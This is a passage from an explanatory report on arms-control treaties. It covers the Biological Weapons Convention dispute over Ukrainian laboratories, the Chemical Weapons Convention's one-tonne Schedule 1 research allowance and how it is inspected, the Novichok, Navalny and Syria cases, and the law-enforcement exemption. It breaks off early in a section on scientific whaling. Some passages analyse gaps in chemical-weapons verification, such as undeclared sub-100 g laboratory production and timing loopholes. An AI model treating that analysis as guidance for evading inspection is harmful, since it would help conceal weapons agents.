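The anthrax letters raised a different problem, because the purpose test applies to a state's reasons for keeping a pathogen and offers little protection against an employee who misuses it. In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, had sent the letters. He had died by suicide before a trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the bureau was right, a laboratory that stayed within the exemption still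 supplied the material for an attack.

Meanwhile, a US State Department compliance review accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme and implied that it might be using its right to defensive research as cover (Arms Control Today, 2005). The evidence included Russia's refusal to give information about its work and the fact that former weapons officials still held influential posts.

### Russia's accusations over Ukraine

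In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American money. Since 2005 the Pentagon had funded work to help Ukraine secure pathogen collections and detect outbreaks, through a programme that grew out of efforts to make the remains of the Soviet weapons complex safe. Some of the laboratories held dangerous pathogens, as public health and veterinary laboratories do. Russia presented the funding and the pathogens as signs of a weapons programme, but offered no good evidence that one existed.

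The ambiguity that had protected Biopreparat now helped Russia accuse Ukraine. Ukraine could show that its laboratories diagnosed diseases, but Russia could always reply that diagnosis was a cover. That March the United Nations said that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but it had no mandate to investigate.

Russia called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, which ended in Geneva on 9 September 2022. According to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), American and Ukrainian experts answered the allegations in detail, with delegations from 89 countries present. This American account presents the meeting as a clear defeat for Russia. Most delegations that took a position rejected the charges, but the parties reached no agreed conclusion, and Russia said its questions remained open.

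Russia then filed the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for its resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Ukraine avoided an inquiry on terms drafted by its invader, but the laboratories also went uninspected.

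Russian officials have since widened the charge. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reported in April that Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, had accused NATO of running more than 300 laboratories in breach of the convention, without producing supporting documents. In May a Russian diplomat accused Germany of running its own military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says that Germany's failure to submit a declaration in 2026, for the first time in 40 years, reinforced this suspicion. A missing declaration is weak evidence of a weapons programme, but Germany would have been better placed to answer the accusation if it had filed one.

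An American release then gave Moscow new material. On 12 June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Her office's statement, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), warned that the war might put laboratories in Ukraine at risk. This warning concerns safety and security and does not show that the laboratories were making weapons. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), a fact-check in the Irish outlet The Journal, found that the declassified documents mentioned neither the 120 laboratories nor American funding.

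Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in September 2026 that Washington and Kyiv had still not answered Russia's questions, and that this showed they could not dispute its facts. Ryabkov ignored the presentations made in Geneva in 2022, but without an inspection Russia can go on calling any answer inadequate.

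### Current findings

The most detailed official allegations come from the United States, which reviews other countries' compliance with arms control treaties every year. In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the US State Department (2025) defined a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep agents "for use or potential use as a weapon". This definition depends on intention, as Article I does. It would exclude an American project that tested a germ bomb only to measure a threat, but a foreign analyst would have to take that motive on trust.

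Most seriously, the report says Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of Articles I and II. Article II required states to destroy their old weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. It cites continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viral weapons, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. It adds that Russia's yearly declarations report nothing new on defence research and have never revealed its military sites. The failure to open those sites in the 1990s still matters because the published evidence consists largely of building work, secrecy and past weapons research.

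The report also finds that North Korea has an offensive programme. North Korea submitted one declaration, in 1990, saying it had nothing to report. The findings on China are more cautious. Chinese military medical institutions have studied marine toxins in ways that could have weapons uses, and the department says it lacks the information to judge whether China eliminated an earlier weapons programme. China has submitted declarations every year since 1989 without mentioning that programme.

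These judgments come from one government and rest partly on intelligence that it does not publish. Russia rejects them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that an earlier edition offered no conclusive evidence and ignored American failings. That edition had found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. The complaint is justified to some extent as a criticism of the procedure, since no state should be the only judge of its own conduct, but it does not address the specific points about undeclared military laboratories.

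The protective exemption matters most in Iran's case. The State Department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate health and defence work to making lethal agents if its leaders gave the order. The department does not know whether they have ordered that this option be preserved, and it still finds it difficult to separate some of Iran's permitted research from work that the convention would ban. Iran has submitted only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete. In earlier declarations it denied having a biodefence programme but acknowledged "some defensive studies".

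## How much of a banned chemical does the Chemical Weapons Convention allow for research?

Like the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on a purpose test, but it also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Its verification annex sets the rules for dividing up that tonne, using the general definition of a chemical weapon in Article II.

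### The purpose test in Article II

Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every precursor used to make one is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes, a limit the biological convention also sets. If a laboratory needs a gram of sarin to calibrate a detector but keeps 50 kg, the surplus is a chemical weapon even if nobody ever loads it into a shell.

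The article lists four groups of permitted purposes. The first covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses, and the second covers protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The third is military use that does not depend on poisoning people. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. The fourth is law enforcement, including riot control. Here too the chemical must suit the purpose, so the police may use tear gas but may not use nerve gas to catch escaping prisoners, an example from the same analysis.

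The exception applies only to chemicals. Munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with those chemicals count as weapons whatever their owner intends.

Article II's definition of a chemical weapon also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, called schedules, which determine what governments declare and what inspectors check. The definition therefore covered Novichok nerve agents before the parties added them to Schedule 1 in 2020, but the weight limits applied to them only after that.

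### One tonne for the whole country

Schedule 1 chemicals have a shorter list of permitted purposes, which leaves out industry, farming and policing. Part VI of the Verification Annex contains the limits, and *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives its full text. A state must meet four conditions at once:

- It uses the chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
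- It strictly limits the types and quantities to what those purposes justify.
- It never holds more than one tonne in total.
- It acquires no more than one tonne in any year, counting production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

The limit on holdings stops a state from building up a large reserve over several years. The limit on acquisition restricts how much can pass through its laboratories, even if they use up everything they make. Both limits apply to the total weight of all Schedule 1 chemicals, so a kilogram of mustard gas counts the same as a kilogram of a far more poisonous nerve agent. The second condition has to account for this difference, because an amount of mustard gas that is reasonable for testing protective suits could be excessive for a nerve agent.

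States have taken very little from their old weapons for permitted uses. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) put the declared stockpiles of the most dangerous class of chemical weapons at about 70,494 tonnes, of which states had withdrawn 2.913 tonnes. They finished destroying the rest in July 2023, so new supplies must now come from production or imports.

### Where a state may make the chemicals

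Part VI also restricts production to four kinds of site.

| Site | Yearly production limit | Permitted purposes | Declaration and routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Up to the national ceiling of 1 tonne | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Yes |
| One other approved facility | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Further approved facilities, with no limit on their number | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
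| Laboratories, with no limit on their number | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

American officials interpreted a government's approval of its single small-scale facility to mean that the government either owns the plant or licenses it closely enough to control it. The annex bars production lines configured for continuous operation, so the plant has to work in batches. No reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

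These limits slow production, but a plant that meets them could still exceed the one-tonne ceiling. If a fifth of the reactor volume ends up as product, at about a kilogram per litre, the plant could make 100 kg in one full round of batches and a tonne in ten. Inspectors therefore need to check its records as well as measure its vessels.

The treaty requires states to destroy or convert weapons plants. Its definition of a weapons plant would include a site that makes nerve agent to test gas masks, so Article II makes an exception for this plant. The article also excludes any site that can make less than a tonne a year, which protects the smaller producers.

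A country can do Schedule 1 work at more than one site, although the name "single small-scale facility" leads many people to think otherwise. An OPCW checklist for national laws (2003) lists three exceptions to the one-site rule, which are the other rows of the table. At the end of 2024, 24 states had declared 28 facilities, so at least four of these were additional sites. The 28 do not include any laboratory making less than 100 g. The rule covers only production, so an institute that obtains a sample and experiments on it does not need to be one of these sites.

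Britain has one declared facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory. In 2025 the government also licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Two of these licences permitted production, but only one British organisation filed a Schedule 1 declaration that year, so any production under those two licences was probably below the 100 g threshold.

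The rules are stricter for protective work, for which a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals at no more than two sites. A small university laboratory may make 50 g for cancer research, but none to test a detector. The annex gives no reason, but the likely one is that protective work needs actual warfare agents and usually serves a defence ministry, so outsiders could most easily mistake it for a weapons programme. *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, forbids private companies and laboratories to make any of these chemicals for protective purposes.

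The wording also leaves a gap at exactly 100 g. Approved facilities may make "more than 100 g" and laboratories "less than 100g", so, read literally, the treaty allows a chemist to make exactly 100 g only at the single small-scale facility.

### Declarations and inspections

A state must describe its existing production facilities within 30 days of joining the convention. It must give 180 days' notice of a new facility or of planned changes to an existing one. It then files two declarations a year on each site. One covers the previous year and is due within 90 days after that year ends. The other gives the planned production for the coming year and is due at least 90 days before that year starts, which in practice means by 2 October.

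According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 24 states declared Schedule 1 plans for 2026, and all but three met the October deadline. Finland was 11 days late, Serbia 26 and Belgium 34.

In its declaration on the previous year, the single small-scale facility reports how much of each chemical it made, received, used, shipped and still held at the end of the year, along with the precursors it used and the largest amount it stored at any time. The opening stock plus production and receipts, minus use and shipments, should equal the closing stock. If it doesn't, inspectors can ask whether the cause was a spill, a bookkeeping mistake or a theft.

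Under the annex, inspectors at the single small-scale facility verify that the state has declared its production correctly and stayed under one tonne. At the approved facilities with a 10 kg limit, they must also check that the plant makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities fit "needs for the declared purpose", and that nobody has diverted any. The single small-scale facility must still justify its quantities under the general conditions, but the annex lists need as an inspection aim only for the 10 kg facilities, perhaps because the drafters relied more on the production ceiling and the limits on vessels at the larger plant.

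Each declared plant needs an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will work, and how often inspectors visit depends on the risk. The British report shows one Schedule 1 inspection every two years since 2017.

Laboratories making less than 100 g are not routinely inspected. American officials explained in the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site that routine checks on such small amounts were not feasible. Another state may still demand a challenge inspection of a particular laboratory, but it first needs grounds to suspect a breach there.

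### Sending the chemicals abroad

A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another State Party and only for the four permitted purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment and report its quantity, recipient and purpose in their next annual declaration.

This double reporting lets the OPCW compare two accounts of the same shipment. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the recipient reported all but one of them. Imports also count towards the recipient's one-tonne limits.

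The 30-day rule caused a public health problem with saxitoxin. More than 30 countries were testing shellfish for the group of poisons that includes saxitoxin, using a mouse test that needed a little of the pure toxin for calibration. The algal blooms that contaminate shellfish are hard to predict, so laboratories sometimes needed new supplies quickly. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) recorded that deliveries that had once taken days could now take six or eight weeks. One supplier's standard unit held only 360 micrograms, and testing required far less than a lethal dose for one person. Scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk and that shipments of less than 5 mg could meet urgent needs.

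The parties responded by adding paragraph 5bis to the annex, with effect from 31 October 1999. For shipments of 5 mg (about 14 of the supplier's units) or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, governments may now notify the OPCW as late as the time of transfer. This removes the delay while still requiring a record of each shipment. The exception does not cover research, although participants at the seminar had also heard that a shortage of radioactively labelled saxitoxin had stopped some work on antidotes.

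Governments then had to change their own laws to match. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) named Finland as the first to report doing so. American importers must notify their government three days before such a shipment, and 45 days before a shipment of any other Schedule 1 chemical.

The Biological Weapons Convention also covers saxitoxin (OPCW, *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet*, 2014), but it doesn't require notice of shipments, so it caused no delay.

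### A worked example

An invented country, Carvania, begins the year with 620 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals at its single small-scale facility. During the year it acquires the following amounts.

| Source | Amount | What the OPCW learns |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | 350 kg | Declaration and inspections |
| Second facility for protective work | 10 kg | Declaration and inspections |
| Three drug companies, making 8, 5 and 3 kg | 16 kg | Declarations and inspections |
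| Import for medical research | 1 kg | Notices and declarations from both governments |
| Sixty university and hospital laboratories, making 50 g each | 3 kg | Nothing as a matter of routine |
| **Total** | **380 kg** | |

Carvania's 380 kg is well within the yearly limit on acquisition. If it uses none of its chemicals, it ends the year with exactly 1,000 kg, the most it may hold. Acquiring another 20 kg would then break the treaty, even though it would have acquired only 400 kg that year. It could make the extra 20 kg lawfully if it first used up or destroyed the same amount.

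Timing also matters. Suppose Carvania makes the extra 20 kg in June and uses up 100 kg in November. Its closing stock is a lawful 920 kg, but it may have broken the limit in between. Countries must therefore declare the largest amount each facility stored during the year. Inspectors cannot add these figures together to find a country's largest total stock, because different plants may have held their largest stocks in different months.

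Using Carvania's declarations, the OPCW can account for 377 kg of the 380 kg the country acquired. The missing 3 kg is less than 1 per cent of the total, but it could contain a very large number of lethal doses if it were nerve agent. The treaty still counts that 3 kg towards the ceiling, so Carvania's government has to keep track of it. Britain tracks such chemicals through licensing, and licence holders report their production and use every year.

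The annex does not limit Carvania to 60 laboratories. In principle, 10,000 laboratories making 99 g each could produce 990 kg without any declaration. Nobody is likely to organise a weapons programme this way, but the only rules against it would be the national ceiling and the purpose test.

### Why the limits are per facility and per year

A limit on each facility suits inspection because inspectors can visit a plant and compare its records with its equipment and stock. A company also knows its own output, but not that of every other laboratory in the country. If the limit applied to each project, a plant could divide one large batch among several projects on paper. Limiting each site also reduces how much a thief or dishonest director could take from it in a year.

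A yearly limit restricts production that a limit on stocks would miss. With only a 10 kg limit on stocks, a drug company could make 10 kg every week and ship it out. Counting by calendar year matches the declarations, but it also lets a laboratory make 99 g in December and another 99 g in January without declaring anything. Small laboratories also have no storage limit of their own, apart from the national ceiling and the need to justify what they hold. One that made and kept 90 g a year would have 900 g after ten years without ever crossing the declaration threshold.

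The purpose test has to cover cases that the weight limits miss. If one of Carvania's laboratories made 50 g of nerve agent for an assassination, it would stay within every weight limit, but the 50 g would be a chemical weapon under Article II. The test also applies to declared plants. If a company made 8 kg for drug trials that needed 200 g, it would be under the 10 kg limit, but inspectors could object that the trials did not need that much.

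## Has the chemical allowance been policed, and what escaped it?

OPCW inspectors visit declared Schedule 1 plants more often than any other kind of industrial site. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024, they inspected 11 of the 28 that year, a rate of about one visit per plant every two and a half years. They inspected 18 per cent of the inspectable plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, a less restricted list, and 3 per cent of ordinary organic chemical plants, a rate of about one visit per plant every 32 years. Each Schedule 1 inspection took about 21 inspector-days, compared with 8 at an ordinary plant.

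### What the inspectors found

The OPCW made 200 industrial inspections of all kinds in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties". Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because the OPCW publishes only combined totals for these results, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 11 inspections took place at a Schedule 1 plant.

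Records of Schedule 1 shipments are unusually consistent. Only one of the 29 shipments declared for 2023 lacked a report from either the sending or the receiving country, while the two countries' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 larger shipments of chemicals on the other two lists. One practical benefit of keeping the permitted activity small is that 29 shipments are much easier to check than several hundred.

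There is no public evidence that anyone has diverted a Schedule 1 chemical from a declared facility to use as a weapon, but inspectors might not notice the loss of a few grams, which could be enough for a murder. They mostly compare records, equipment and stocks. They took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022. A government that wanted a secret supply of nerve agent would also have little reason to make it in a plant that inspectors visit. The limits may therefore have kept declared plants within the rules but had little effect on a state prepared to make the agent elsewhere.

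The number of inspections has not fully recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year until 2019 and about 80 in each of the next two years. In March 2026, Britain called for a return to 241 a year in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

### Nerve agents that were not on the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked at the institute responsible, described the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, a few months before the convention opened for signature. The Russian authorities jailed him and put him on trial, then dropped the case in 1994. The convention's lists did not include the agents, even after Mirzayanov published their structures in a 2008 book. A leaked cable from 2009 shows that the US government told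 its diplomats to avoid discussing the book. One plausible reason for this reluctance is that the lists are public, so adding a new agent would show other states and terrorists what to make.

Article II's purpose test always covered the agents, but a laboratory making a small amount for research did not have to declare them under Schedule 1, so inspectors had no routine reason to look for them.

In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison. British prosecutors charged three Russians, whom the government identified as military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President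 Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

The British government said in 2018 that Russia had made and stored small quantities of Novichok within the previous decade, and had studied ways of delivering nerve agents, including putting them on door handles. It presented this as an intelligence assessment and did not publish the evidence. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical used in Salisbury and noted its high purity, but they were not asked to find out who had made it. The case against Russia therefore depends on the police investigation and intelligence as well as the chemistry.

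Russia denies responsibility. It says it had no Novichok programme and finished destroying its declared stockpile, under OPCW supervision, in 2017. Russian officials suggested that the poison could have come from one of several Western countries, including Britain and the Czech Republic, and proposed a joint investigation. The OPCW's Executive Council, the 41-state body that oversees the organisation between annual conferences, voted down the proposal in April 2018.

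In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, gave Moscow some support by saying that a Czech military laboratory in Brno had made, tested and destroyed a small quantity of A-230, a Novichok agent, the previous year. Czech military and civilian intelligence services disagreed about whether A-230 counted as a Novichok, and he sided with the military. His statement weakened any argument that only Russia could have made such an agent. But it did not connect the Brno work to Salisbury, where British investigators had identified a related compound, A-234.

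If Zeman's account was correct, the Czech work was probably lawful protective research. But it shows how little the treaty required a state to report about an unlisted agent, even one it made for good reasons.

The parties closed part of this gap in November 2019, when they agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents and some other nerve agents to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the lists. The additions came from two proposals, one by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other by Russia, and took effect on 7 June 2020. Since then, a defence laboratory that makes a listed Novichok to test a detector has had to do so at one of its country's declared sites.

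About ten weeks later, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent. The OPCW's analysis found a nerve agent that was structurally similar to the newly listed chemicals but not itself listed, although some of the new entries cover whole families of related compounds. Russian doctors said they had found no poison, and Moscow accused Germany of withholding its evidence.

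Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in 2024. In November 2026 Britain said in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that he had "highly likely" been killed with epibatidine, a poison first found in frogs. Russia denies killing him. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. If the British account is right, updating the lists did not stop the poisoners, who could choose an unlisted substance. The purpose test covers all these substances, but it does not help inspectors decide where to look.

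### Syria's incomplete declarations

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 27 weapons production facilities, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

The declaration was incomplete. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, six warfare agents and many munitions. The OPCW had raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions and had resolved only seven. Inspectors also regularly visited two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state body central to the weapons programme. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, and six years later they had still not established how it got there.

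President Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and blamed its opponents for the attacks. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, Assad said that Syria had given up its arsenal and that reports of the attack were fabricated. Inspectors had good reason to doubt this, but they could not search the country for weapons the government had not declared. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

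The fall of Assad's government in December 2024 gave inspectors access. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 places may have been involved in chemical weapons work besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 of these additional places and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The bombs were the same type as those used in the attack on Khan Shaykhun, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026), and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026) reports a Syrian official's count of more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin.

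Russia, Assad's main ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame. Its delegate told the Security Council in June that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*. Syria's new leaders do have an interest in exposing the old ones, but the evidence is much harder to dismiss than testimony alone. The inspectors saw the munitions themselves, and laboratories designated by the OPCW identified warfare agents in samples from buried barrels.

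ThePrint reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told the council in September that Syria had since declared another production facility and two storage facilities. The Executive Council voted in July to restore Syria's rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and that in early November a team found what may be further weapons equipment.

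In its May report the OPCW still listed 19 unresolved issues and would not call Syria's declaration complete. Syria's army was also investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area.

Syria could leave laboratories and weapons off its declarations, so it did not need to abuse the research allowance. Years before Assad fell, the inspectors established that these declarations could not be right, which is more than anyone achieved with the Soviet Union's declarations under the biological convention. But the inspectors could not find the missing weapons until Syria's government changed.

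### The law-enforcement exemption

The convention sets no weight limit on toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Governments declare which riot-control agents they hold, such as tear gas, but not how much. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared such agents.

The word "including" has caused a long dispute. On a narrow reading, police may use only riot-control agents, whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends, apart from special cases such as execution by lethal injection. On a broader reading, police may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 if its type and quantity suit the task. It would allow powerful sedatives that act on the central nervous system, such as relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. These drugs have medical uses and are not on the schedules.

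Russian forces used such a chemical in October 2002, after Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Nearly three days into the siege, the security services pumped an aerosol through the ventilation system and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the chemical and the poorly organised rescue. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on a fentanyl derivative and insisted that such substances were not lethal in themselves. British government scientists later found traces of two fentanyl derivatives, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

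The Russian government regarded the operation as lawful policing, and no party brought a formal complaint of a breach. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the decision to use the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, but found that Russia's poor planning of the rescue and medical care had. The court was applying human rights law, so its judgment did not settle what the chemical convention allows.

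The medical objection to these aerosols is that nobody can control the dose. A person near a vent inhales more than one at the back of the hall, and a dose that puts a healthy adult to sleep can stop a child's breathing. Supporters reply that in a siege the alternative may be gunfire or a bomb, and a sedative could save most of the hostages. This is a serious argument for using them in an emergency, but accepting it would also give governments a reason to develop and stockpile chemicals and spraying equipment that could be used in war.

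In December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that aerosol use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, arguing that a majority should not narrow the convention by decision when it has an amendment procedure, and that the category was poorly defined because many drugs act on the nervous system.

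The procedural objection has some merit, because states that joined on the broader reading did not consent to a change. Supporters answered that they were clarifying what the exemption already meant, and the convention makes its annual conference responsible for overseeing how states carry it out. The decision is also narrow, since it sets no limit on stocks, requires no declarations and leaves open the use of the same drugs in other forms, such as darts.

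The limits on Schedule 1 did not lead to the Moscow operation, since the security services wanted a sedative rather than a nerve agent. But a government interested in new incapacitating chemicals has more freedom under the law-enforcement exemption than under the research allowance. It can stockpile them without reporting the amount, and other states can object only by arguing about the purpose of the stockpile.

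Tear gas has raised a similar problem in Ukraine. Police may use it against rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 Russian uses of munitions containing riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. After an incident in September 2024, Ukraine gave the OPCW a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS.

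The OPCW concluded from the documentation that Ukraine had kept proper custody of the samples, but it did not determine who had dropped the grenade. Ukraine's own investigation blamed Russian troops in a report published in November 2026. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* quotes him as calling the accusations "absolutely groundless" and says Russia has given the OPCW data on toxic chemicals used by Ukraine. The laboratory results make a tear-gas attack at the trench likely, but attributing it to Russia still depends mainly on Ukrainian evidence.

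### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Any party to the convention may demand a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

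The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The state can cover equipment or papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The inspectors may stay for 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

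No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. One likely reason is the delay the timetable allows. Inspectors might still find traces of a large production line after four and a half days, but a small laboratory could move its few grams of nerve agent in an afternoon. The accuser also needs to name a site, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence.

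Governments may also worry that demanding an inspection will prompt a demand in return. The United States has weakened its own position with its 1998 law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty gives the accused state no such right.

States have used less confrontational procedures instead. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples after the Salisbury attack, Germany did so after the attack on Navalny, and Ukraine after the attack in the trench. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia about Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

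The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place in Syria. A joint investigation with the United Nations then identified those responsible until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. The parties voted the following year to give the OPCW its own team to do that job. That team has blamed Assad's forces for several attacks, but in February 2024 it also concluded that the Islamic State group had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea in 2015. The fact-finding mission reported in 2024 that it had found too little evidence to confirm three other alleged attacks. These findings are evidence that the OPCW does not simply assemble cases against Russia and its allies.

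These procedures mostly begin after an attack, when there are victims to examine and samples to collect. They can help identify an attacker, but they are poorly suited to finding a laboratory before anyone uses what it makes, which a challenge inspection could do. In a joint statement on Ukraine in November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union asked the OPCW to identify the people responsible for the attacks, rather than to inspect a site in Russia.

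## How did scientific whaling work before 2014, and why did expert review not restrain it?

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the whaling convention lets each government decide how large its own nationals' research programmes can be.

### What Article VIII allows

Article VIII of the 1946 convention lets governments grant special permits for whaling "for purposes of scientific research". The government that grants a permit sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and can revoke the permit at any time. Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the moratorium on commercial whaling, the sanctuaries and the ban on factory ships.

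Article VIII's wording on permits, almost unchanged from the 1937 agreement, did little harm while whalers could hunt commercially anyway. The moratorium on commercial whaling made a permit the only way for some countries to continue whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) could not remove this exemption by voting, because its votes can amend only the Schedule and Article VIII is in the treaty itself.

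The article's second paragraph requires the permit holder to process the carcasses as far as practicable and to deal with the proceeds as its government directs. This avoids waste but also means a research programme earns more when it kills more whales. Japan used the income from whale meat to fund further research.

"Thinks fit" applies to the number of whales and the conditions of the permit, but the wording is less clear on whether it also lets a government decide what counts as research. Japan claimed wide discretion, arguing that the state issuing the permit was best placed to judge a proposal from its own nationals. Australia and New Zealand replied that whether a permit was for research was a question of fact, which other states could dispute. No court ruled on this before 2014, so in practice each government followed its own reading.

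Japan's government issued its scientific whaling permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987 that the government subsidised and supervised, so refusing a permit would have meant cancelling its own programme. *The whaling issue* (Clapham, Childerhouse and colleagues, 2007) reports that the institute's director was a former official of the Fisheries Agency, which funded the institute, and that a company called Kyodo Senpaku killed the whales.

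### From the moratorium to JARPA

Japan objected to the moratorium after the commission adopted it in 1982, and the objection exempted Japan from the ban. Japan withdrew the objection in 1986, which Australia attributed to the threat of American trade sanctions. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986/87 Antarctic season, in which its fleet caught 1,941 minke whales commercially. The next season, Japan began the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA).

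Japan's 1987 plan proposed killing 825 Antarctic minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke sample to 300, explaining that a longer programme could produce accurate results from fewer whales a year. It raised the minke sample to 400, plus or minus 10 per cent, from the 1995/96 season.

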